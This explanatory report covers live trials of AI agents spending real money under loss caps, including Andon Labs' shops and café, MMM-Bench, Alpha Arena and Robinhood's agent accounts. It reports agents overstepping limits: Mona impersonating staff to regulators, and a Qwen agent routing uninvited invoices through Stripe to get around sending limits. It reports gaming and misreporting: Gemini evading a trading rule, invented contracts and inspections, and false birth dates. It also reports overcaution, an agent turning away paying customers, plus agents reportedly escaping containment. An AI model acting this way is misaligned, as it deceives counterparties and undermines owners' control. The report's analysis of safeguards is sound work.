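# Live trials of autonomous AI agents with real money and capped losses

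## How a live trial with capped losses works

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps without a person directing each one. With access to a bank card, a brokerage account or a cryptocurrency wallet, an agent can compare offers, place orders, pay invoices and accept a supplier's terms. Companies and researchers already let agents trade and buy data with real money, and some agents run small shops on fixed budgets, as in experiments by the company Andon Labs.

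In a capped trial, the organiser tests an AI agent in real conditions and limits exposure, the largest possible loss at a given moment, in advance. The aim is to learn how the agent behaves among real sellers, customers and markets while keeping any losses small.

Only some chatbots need such a trial. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) counts software as a financial actor once it can create or discharge obligations, for instance by paying for data, routing an order or signing a transaction. A crude script with authority over a wallet may therefore qualify, even though a fluent assistant that only explains a risk report does not. The possible loss depends much more on the permissions an owner grants than on how clever the model is.

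### Why simulation does not replace a live trial

Simulations cost little to run, can be repeated, and reveal many faults. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) revised their agents' instructions 24 times before letting 3,505 agents trade real ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for 21 days. In the tests, the agents cited rules that nobody had given them in 57% of their decisions to sell. Rewording the instructions reduced this to 3% before any user had money at stake. The same team had earlier run a much larger simulation, with 36,651 agents, but did not count it as evidence of reliable trading because its currency had no real-world value.

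One gap between simulations and live trials is in how counterparties, the people or firms on the other side of a deal, behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured it by having 451 people, instead of the usual language model, play the customer for one customer-service agent across 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers volunteered their order numbers at the start and stayed polite when the conversation went badly, which real customers often don't. The 451 people were crowd-workers with no refund of their own at stake, so the gap for real customers could be wider or narrower.

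Simulated markets also fall short of real ones, which contain hidden information, changing conditions and delayed feedback. *Business Arena* (2026) says that a simplified market is easier to score but lacks much of what makes business hard. Simulations can also give misleading evidence about safeguards. In the case study in *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a strong result in favour of a market safeguard depended largely on the software scaffold around the models, and changing the simulated sellers' incentives did not change their profits in any consistent direction.

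Sellers may also try to defraud an agent. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models real digital dollars and 80 payment tasks among simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget error, so the best current models can buy carefully. But the traps were scripted, and a human fraudster who sees one trick fail will try another. One such trick is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction.

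The trading system in *OOM-RL* (2026) did well in simulation but lost money when it traded daily in a live market, because the simulation had not reproduced the real cost of trading. Simulations also leave out legal consequences, since simulated contracts aren't binding, the experimenter can reset payments, and there is no real supplier who could sue.

### The kinds of limit

Most of the limits in use come from finance and commerce, and they work at different points between the agent's decision and the loss.

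- A funded balance is money that the owner places in a separate account and that is all the agent can directly spend. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models trade on the outcomes of real events, gave each agent an isolated $10,000 account with no borrowing, no top-ups and no transfers to other accounts.
- A spending cap limits the amount an agent may pay per transaction or per period.
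- A rate limit restricts how many payments or orders an agent can send in a given time. The handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second.
- A position limit is a ceiling on how much of one asset or contract a trader may hold. *Prediction Arena* set it at 15% of an account's value in any one market.
- A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order must pass before it reaches the market, for example whether the account can cover the order and its fees.
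- A kill switch stops one trader or agent and cancels its open orders. The British legal text *Resilience of Trading Systems* applies it to unexecuted orders only, so completed trades stand.
- A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far. The trading venue operates it, and the agent's owner has no say in when it trips.
- Escrow is money that a third party holds and releases only when both sides have met agreed conditions. Software can enforce a simple condition of this kind, but as Gong points out, it cannot by itself judge whether a data service delivered anything of economic value.

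Owners may also write a mandate, a record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. A mandate can block payments only if software checks them against it.

The software that enforces the limits has to sit outside the model. In their tests, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the agents' instructions to the first, and the share of reasoning records that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. If a limit exists only in the instructions, its placement could similarly affect whether the agent considers it. In their live market, the surrounding system therefore enforced the maximum trade size, and the agent's credentials allowed it to swap tokens but not to withdraw funds or change its own settings. Gong likewise wants spending caps, approved payees and time windows enforced as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the rest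 of the agent's software misbehaves.

### The loss bound

For an agent that makes payments, a funded balance, a spending cap and a rate limit together give a ceiling on direct loss, meaning money that leaves the account:

direct loss ≤ the smaller of B and (p × r × t)

The most the owner can lose is the smaller of B and p × r × t, where B is the funded balance, p is the largest payment the agent can make, r is the number of payments it can make per hour, and t is the hours until someone stops it. Suppose the balance is $1,000, payments are capped at $50, the agent can make ten payments an hour, and the owner notices a fault and stops it after 30 minutes. The owner loses at most 50 × 10 × 0.5, or $250. If nobody notices, the agent can empty the account in two hours, and the loss stops at $1,000.

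Each quantity in the formula has to be an enforced maximum rather than an average from periods when the agent worked well. In February 2026, a stranger on social media asked a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde for a small donation, and the agent sent its entire holding of one token in a single transfer. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the value at $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts it at roughly $250,000 and reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. On either figure, the agent had no effective cap per payment, so p was as large as B, and even an alert owner could not have saved any of the holding.

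Without a prepaid balance that can run out, losses can build up more slowly and go unnoticed. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes two agents in a research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received a $47,000 bill for use of the underlying models. The team paid in arrears, so no account ran out of money, and nobody was watching the cost. If the cost built up evenly, it came to about $4,300 a day, and checking the spending daily would have cut the loss by about 90%.

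Some firms may prefer not to give the agent a balance. In the trade publication PYMNTS, *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents need permission to spend rather than money of their own, with the cash staying in the company's central treasury. This is convenient for the treasurer, but B then becomes whatever the treasury will pay out, so only the caps and how fast someone reacts limit the loss.

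The formula treats payments as evenly spaced. A limiter that allows ten payments per clock hour would permit ten just before eleven o'clock and ten just after. At $50 each, these would empty the $1,000 account within minutes. Requiring at least six minutes between payments prevents this.

Software can also get the arithmetic wrong. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets for model use, from public reports about 21 software frameworks. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. One recurring fault occurs when an agent splits its work among several sub-agents. Each sub-agent reads the remaining budget before any of the others has recorded its spending, so each proceeds as if the full amount were available. When Khan reproduced the fault, the system overspent in 30 runs out of 30. With a counter that made the sub-agents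 take turns, it overspent in none. Keeping real money in a separate prepaid account gives some protection, since a payment provider that checks the balance will refuse the excess even if the agent's own ledger shows money left.

One simple way to find out whether a limit works is to remove it and see whether any test fails. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a spending limit in its own software that looked correct in everything an operator could inspect, but nothing enforced it. The developers found the defect only when they asked "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" The defect had cost them nothing because the workload was a demonstration.

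A trading agent can keep losing money after a kill switch cancels its outstanding orders, because it may still hold assets whose price is falling. Its losses cannot exceed the funded balance unless it can borrow money or sell assets it does not own. In that case, the account can fall below zero, and the owner owes the difference.

### Liability outside the account

Suppose the same agent, with its $1,000 balance, accepts a one-year service contract at $400 a month with nothing due on signing. No money moves, so the contract doesn't trigger any cap or rate limit. But the owner may owe $4,800, nearly five times the supposed maximum loss. This is liability outside the account, meaning a debt, contract or legal claim that the agent creates and the funded balance does not cover. It adds to the direct loss, and the formula does not include it.

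Courts are likely to enforce a contract that an agent makes during a trial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted a uniform act on electronic transactions. The Massachusetts version provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or agreed (Massachusetts General Court, *Automated transactions; contracts*). The act lets individuals escape a transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, and sellers cannot remove that right through their terms. This right would be a weak defence for a company that had deliberately switched off human review to run a trial.

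The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that countries can enact, takes the same approach. It was drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. An optional article makes an exception if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The exception might release an owner whose agent offers a thousand times the going price. It would do little for an owner whose agent signs an ordinary service contract, because the supplier has no reason to suspect that the owner did not expect it.

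*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews the work of the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI agent is a tool and not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person that is liable for losses and so needs its own assets. On this view, the AI agent cannot bear a debt itself, the $1,000 never belongs to it, and the account limits only what the software can spend. A supplier with a valid claim can pursue the owner's other assets.

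An agent's running costs also add to the potential loss, and they are easy to forget. In the research half of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the model Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of less than one cent per question on data, while the computing to run it cost $2.20. The task budget capped only the data purchases. A trial that limits only the money in an agent's wallet can therefore leave the larger expense uncapped.

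### Who can be hurt

The loss cap limits only the owner's losses. It does not protect the counterparty or the public, who can also lose.

The counterparty might be a supplier who delivers goods on credit and then finds the account empty, or a customer who relies on a false promise. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Mik discusses, the tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website, not a separate entity. A large airline can pay such a claim, but if the agent's owner is a company with no assets beyond the funded balance, a tight cap leaves the counterparty with the rest of the loss. Escrow helps because the seller can see that the money exists before delivering.

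Limits on single agents do little to protect the public, including everyone else in the market, when many agents act alike. All 3,505 agents in Barton and colleagues' live market ran on the same model. In an earlier test, agents misread a token's payout rules during a price crash and sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Each order could have been within its own agent's cap. Position limits and circuit breakers are meant to limit this kind of harm. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, generally adds together accounts under common ownership or control so that a trader cannot escape a position limit by splitting a position (*Position Limits for Derivatives*).

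An agent can harm outsiders without spending any money. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, and that it is legally unclear who must pay. Capping the models' funds at one dollar would not have reduced that damage. The relevant limit is on what an agent can access. *Prediction Arena* allowed its agents an exchange's trading interface, a web search tool and a place to keep notes, and blocked everything else.

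## Andon Labs: AI agents running small businesses on fixed budgets

Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, has let AI agents run real businesses. The first was a refrigerator in an office lunchroom, and by December 2026 they included a shop, a café and 15 online companies. Each agent had a fixed budget. The agents' other powers, such as writing to strangers, opening supplier accounts and choosing staff, generally grew from one trial to the next and caused much of the trouble.

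### Project Vend at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Andon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging service. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent started with a set sum and was told it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon's employees restocked the fridge and charged the shop by the hour. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

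The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, a running joke among the staff, and offered them for less than it had paid.

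On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon employee and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not establish what triggered this. The episode baffled some employees but did no other harm, partly because the agent could not email outsiders. If it could have, a real wholesaler might have acted on a message about a signed contract.

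Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes what the two companies changed next. They upgraded the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a person made each purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

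Adding a second agent worked less well. This agent, named Seymour Cash, became chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A trial that uses one agent to check another's spending could have the same problem.

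In the second phase, Seymour drew up a contract that required no payment on signing but exposed the shop to unlimited losses. An employee had proposed fixing the price of onions for January. Seymour's terms covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price in cash. If onions had doubled in price, the shop would have owed $260, and if they had quadrupled, $780. Seymour dropped the plan only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire.

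Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to break it. They manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The free goods included a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The outcome was tolerable for the owner because the machine had little to lose beyond its stock.

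### Seven machines and a human buyer

By August 2025 Andon had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Six different models managed the machines, which together sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 users, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's team intervened regularly.

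The largest loss was only on paper. An agent running a vending machine held a "happy hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit, so he got nearly $49,000 of credit for nothing. The agent also accepted special orders at $1 an item, including one for a Tesla Cybertruck. It later estimated that its happy-hour sales had cost about $493,000, when its account held about $1,000.

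After someone questioned the scheme, the agent asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the orders. The customers were mostly testing the system, and Andon mentions no attempt to enforce the promises. UNCITRAL's exception for actions that the other party knew the owner did not expect might defeat a claim to a one-dollar car. A stranger who had bought $50 of credit in what looked like an ordinary promotion would have a better claim, and a thousand such buyers could do as much damage as the one customer did.

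Andon required a person to complete the final step of each purchase, and this check stopped some bad orders. In one case, somebody made a Slack profile identical to an Andon employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but no purchase followed because a person still had to place the order. A human reviewer also held back an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent tried to license research algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend.

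Andon found false statements harder to catch. One of its founders asked an agent for the latest monthly safety inspection, which did not exist. The agent replied with a summary that gave a date, listed the systems inspected and reported no fire hazards. Andon used other models to monitor the agents' messages in real time, but these models received only a short stretch of each conversation and often could not verify whether an agent's statements were true.

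### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic dropped human approval of deals for a week-long market among its staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with a budget of $100 per employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

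Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions, but participants had to hand over goods in only one, the real run. They learned which run was real after filling in a survey about all four. In the real run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

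This design let Anthropic measure how much money a bad agent would lose without any participant actually losing it. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent in another run sold it to the same buyer for $65. On average, Opus got $3.64 more than Haiku for the same item, in a market where the median price was $12. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. A trial's organiser therefore can't rely on users' satisfaction to find out whether an agent is losing them money.

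The market was also unusually safe. The traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other, and Anthropic settled the accounts afterwards with gift cards. The company says the lack of human approval does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

### Andon Market

By June 2026 the vending machine at Anthropic was running so smoothly that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) it had started to become "a bit boring" after six months. Andon had already opened a larger business in April, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market that sells books, candles, prints and games. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Andon signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, set the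 prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

Accounts differ on how much Luna can do without human approval. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules that no human approved first. But Moneywise reports that Andon's operations team still approves significant purchases. The effective cap on a single unapproved payment therefore depends on what the team considers significant.

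The lease was a larger commitment than any order for stock. Petersson told reporters that Andon had to sign it, so the company owes the rent however the shop performs. Over the 36-month lease, the $100,000 budget allows less than $2,800 a month for rent, wages and stock. Luna spent about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. If the money runs out before the lease ends, Andon must either add to the budget or close the shop and deal with the landlord. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September Slashdot summarised a local reporter's visit under a headline saying that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

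Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing for Andon. If that is right, Andon may have reasons to keep funding losses that an ordinary shopkeeper would cut short, so the original budget is a weaker guide to how much the company is prepared to lose.

The dismissal in August involved more human intervention than the headlines suggested. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon's staff eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably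 have acted much sooner.

Andon, not the agent, formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, which protects the workers if the agent runs out of money or judges them badly. Andon therefore owes the wages and would have to answer any wrongful dismissal claim, regardless of how much of the $100,000 is left.

### The Stockholm café

In Sweden, Andon signed the lease on a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run the business. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. When a wholesaler delivers before billing, the owner takes on a debt outside Mona's budget.

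The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona ordered some useless stock: 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that called for fresh ones.

PYMNTS also reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A spending cap could not have blocked those emails, because sending them cost nothing. They misled the regulators about who was writing to them, and the employees could have had to answer for statements they never made.

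Mona also applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit. It could file the form by itself because the police's online service did not ask for BankID, Sweden's electronic proof of identity. It attached a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY".

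Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the experiment took up the time of the police and the suppliers, who never agreed to take part. He wants the operators of such trials to approve any outgoing action that affects other people. Approval makes the agent slower and the test less realistic, which is a serious drawback in a trial meant to show how an agent behaves on its own. But a reviewer who holds back an email still learns what the agent tried to send. Andon found out about the MIT email this way, and MIT never had to deal with it.

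### MMM-Bench: fifteen companies for 77 hours

Andon's most recent trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), has the clearest cash limit of the series. Three models each devised and started five online businesses and competed to make the most profit. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The agents could also create sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

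All 15 lost money. The losses and sales below come from Andon's results, and the revenue figures from Faisal.

| Model | Loss of each business | Total loss | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $447 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $1,013 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $1,282 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

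The total loss was $2,742, or 18% of the $15,000 at stake. The largest single loss was $503, about half the capital of a business run by Claude that printed funeral programmes to order. No business came close to emptying its account, so the trial did not test what happens when an agent reaches its limit.

Andon ranked the models by average profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. Its businesses spent about $89 each, including $65 on advertising, while Claude's took in about $140 each but spent about $342. Astra had calculated that the most profitable strategy was to do nothing. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon attributes this more to pessimism than to data. Over the 77 hours, however, Astra's pessimism was justified, since an agent that left all five accounts untouched would have broken even and beaten all three models.

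All 12 sales came through Google Ads. According to Faisal, Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same ads would have brought in about $1,640 in revenue against costs of about $1,710, so Claude would have roughly broken even before the cost of filling the extra orders. A longer trial might also have favoured the agents that spent money early to find customers.

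With five businesses per model, the order of the first two, Astra and Claude, is uncertain. Their average losses differ by $113, about 1.3 times the standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance. The $167 gap between Astra and Gemini is about three times its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

The profit ranking does not account for other differences in how the agents behaved. Astra was cautious about more than spending. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. This caution made it bad at running a business, but also kept it from making contracts that its owner would have to honour. Gemini was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. It also promised customers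 things it did not yet have, and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity."

Such losses would have been hard to predict from the agents' results in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a vending business, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the winning model, finishes a year with an average of $15,515. The comparison is loose, because running a simulated vending business for a year is a very different task from selling online for three days.

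### Commitments beyond the budget

An agent can make commitments far larger than its balance, as another company's trial in August 2026 shows. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100 and sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work that nobody had ordered.

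One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent nearly all of the invoices. It had advertised its code-checking service by email until it reached its provider's sending limit. It then paid for a second email service, which blocked it after 113 messages. Next it used Stripe, because the payment company emails invoices to customers itself and the agent's sending limits did not apply. It billed 50 strangers $12,350, about 41 times its own budget. The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales action. Bottleneck Labs halted the run when complaints arrived and voided the invoices. If some recipients had paid, the agent's balance would have risen, so a monitor that tracked only losses would not have flagged the problem.

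The agents' computing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what they spent from their accounts. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports a loss of $447 in an earlier test with a single agent, although the agent's balance fell by only $99.50. MMM-Bench's $2,742 figure also excludes the cost of running the models.

An owner can estimate some of these commitments beforehand. Rent is a monthly sum for a known number of months, wages run until the end of a notice period, and a provider can cap the computing bill. At Andon Market, the owner could still lose the unspent part of the $100,000 plus the remaining rent and any wages due, minus whatever the landlord could recover by letting the shop again. Agents that trade shares from a funded account and cannot hire staff or sign leases avoid most of these commitments.

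The harm from false statements is harder to measure, because it depends on who receives them and what that person does next. In these trials, it depended largely on whether the messages could reach people outside the trial. Claudius claimed to have signed a contract that did not exist, but it had no working email. The agent that wrote to MIT had a human reviewer. Mona's emails reached the city authorities, and the Qwen agent's invoices reached 50 people who had to work out whether they owed anything.

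## Alpha Arena and Robinhood: AI agents trading from separate funded accounts

An agent that only trades avoids most of the commitments that Andon's agents made, but it can still lose more than its funded balance if it borrows or promises to pay later.

### Alpha Arena

The AI company Nof1 ran the first season of its trading contest, Alpha Arena, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. It gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid without human intervention. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price without owning the coin. They could bet that the price would rise or that it would fall (a short position), and they could use leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money behind it.

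According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account every two to three minutes, but no news. It could then open, hold or close a position in one of six cryptocurrencies. For each new position, it chose the size and leverage and wrote an exit plan with one price for taking a profit and another for cutting its losses.

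Four of the six models lost money. The final balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which took them from Nof1's founder. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives different losses for the same four models.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Profit or loss (ForkLog) | Profit or loss (Protos) |
|---|---|---|---|
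| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +$2,231 | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +$489 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −$4,201 | −$3,081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −$4,555 | −$5,671 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −$5,792 | −$4,531 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −$5,874 | −$6,267 |

On ForkLog's figures, the six accounts together lost about $17,700, or 30% of the $60,000 at stake, in just over two weeks.

The result depended heavily on when the contest stopped. Protos reports that on 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. Qwen then lost most of its gain and DeepSeek nearly all of it. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck and that a single season could not identify the best trading model. In the next season, Season 1.5, the models traded US shares. According to Aigazine, a newcomer, Grok 4.20, won with a gain of 12.11% in two weeks. Most of the others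 lost money again. The account of Qwen3 Max, the first season's winner, later stood at $5,953.

Qwen paid $1,654 in trading fees, about 43% of what it had made before fees. In Nof1's trial runs before the contest, the models had traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 therefore encouraged fewer, larger positions and introduced leverage, which reduced fees but increased the possible loss from a single trade.

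In one of those earlier tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaded a temporary Nof1 rule against choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it could not hold a fourth time. It then issued a command to change its trading plan, gave a bland justification, and went back to holding. The rule was harmless, but an agent could evade a cap on trade size in the same way, by splitting one large order into several small ones.

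### Leverage and forced liquidation

Suppose an agent has $1,000 and uses tenfold leverage to take a $10,000 position in a coin. If the price falls by 1%, the agent loses $100, a tenth of its money. A 10% fall would use up the whole $1,000, but the exchange closes the position before then. If it requires at least $300 to remain, this forced liquidation happens once the price has fallen 7%. The agent is left with $300, minus fees, even if the price recovers minutes later. An agent that had bought $1,000 worth of the coin without leverage would be down $70 and would still own the coin.

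A leveraged position loses its whole deposit when the price falls by one divided by the leverage, and the exchange liquidates it somewhat earlier. In an Alpha Arena trade published by Nof1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 of a bitcoin at $108,026 with twentyfold leverage, so a deposit of about $3,350 supported a position of about $67,000. A 5% fall would have used up the deposit, and the exchange would have closed the position at $103,972, a fall of 3.75%. Claude had set an exit at $106,361, where it would have lost about $1,030. The price rose instead, and the position closed automatically at its target of $111,000, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

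Shortly before that sale, Claude's three open positions totaled about $91,000, while its account was worth $12,300. A 1% fall in all three coins would have cost about 7% of the account.

Liquidation caps losses only if the exchange can sell close to the trigger price. If the price in the first example drops 15% before the exchange finds a buyer, the position loses $1,500 and the account falls to minus $500. The market's rules determine who pays the shortfall. A broker that lent the money can usually claim the shortfall from the customer.

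### The Hong Kong currency study

In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school began a larger comparison, in which ten AI agents, each running on a different model, traded currencies, precious metals and the S&P index at live prices. Each agent started with $100,000 and had the same tools, data and leverage settings, and the researchers gave them no strategy. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports the first six weeks. It is unclear from the announcement whether the $100,000 was real money or a practice balance, so the study is firmer evidence about the models' decisions than about real trading costs.

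Alibaba's Qwen again came first, with a gain of 9.9%, and DeepSeek came last, with a loss of 15.1%, a gap of $25,000 on accounts of this size. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage, and their accounts fell further in value along the way. GPT-5.4 took little risk and finished close to its starting balance. Frequent trading didn't help either. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen made between 500 and 800.

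Qwen would have had a one-in-ten chance of repeating its Alpha Arena win even if all ten agents were equally good. DeepSeek went from second place in the first contest to last in this one, although both Qwen and DeepSeek had new versions by then. A few profitable weeks are therefore weak grounds for giving a trading agent more money.

### When the balance is a true ceiling

What the agent is allowed to do determines whether the funded balance limits its owner's trading losses. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. The trader who sells ("writes") the option must complete the trade if the buyer uses that right.

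| What the agent does | The most it can lose on the trade |
|---|---|
| Buys shares or coins with its own cash | The price it paid |
| Buys an option with its own cash | The price it paid |
| Buys shares partly with borrowed money | The full price, including the borrowed part, plus interest |
| Sells borrowed shares (a short sale) | No fixed limit, because the price can keep rising |
| Writes an option to buy shares it does not own | No fixed limit |
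| Writes an option that lets someone sell it shares | The agreed price of the shares, minus the fee it received |

Suppose an agent with $1,000 sells someone a $200 option to buy 100 shares from it at $50 each. The agent does not own the shares. A takeover bid then lifts the price to $80, so the agent must buy the shares for $8,000 and sell them for $5,000, a loss of $3,000. The account holds $1,200, so the owner owes another $1,800. Brokers require collateral for such trades, but a sudden price jump can cause a loss that exceeds it.

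A trial's organiser can avoid these cases by using an account that doesn't allow borrowing and by having the broker block short sales and written options, rather than relying on the agent's instructions to prevent them.

### Robinhood's agentic accounts

Robinhood, a US brokerage with about 29 million customers, opened its platform to outside AI agents on 27 May 2026. Customers could connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT and let it trade shares from a dedicated account. The agent could use only the money in that account, according to Robinhood (2026). Over the summer, Robinhood also let agents trade options and cryptocurrencies.

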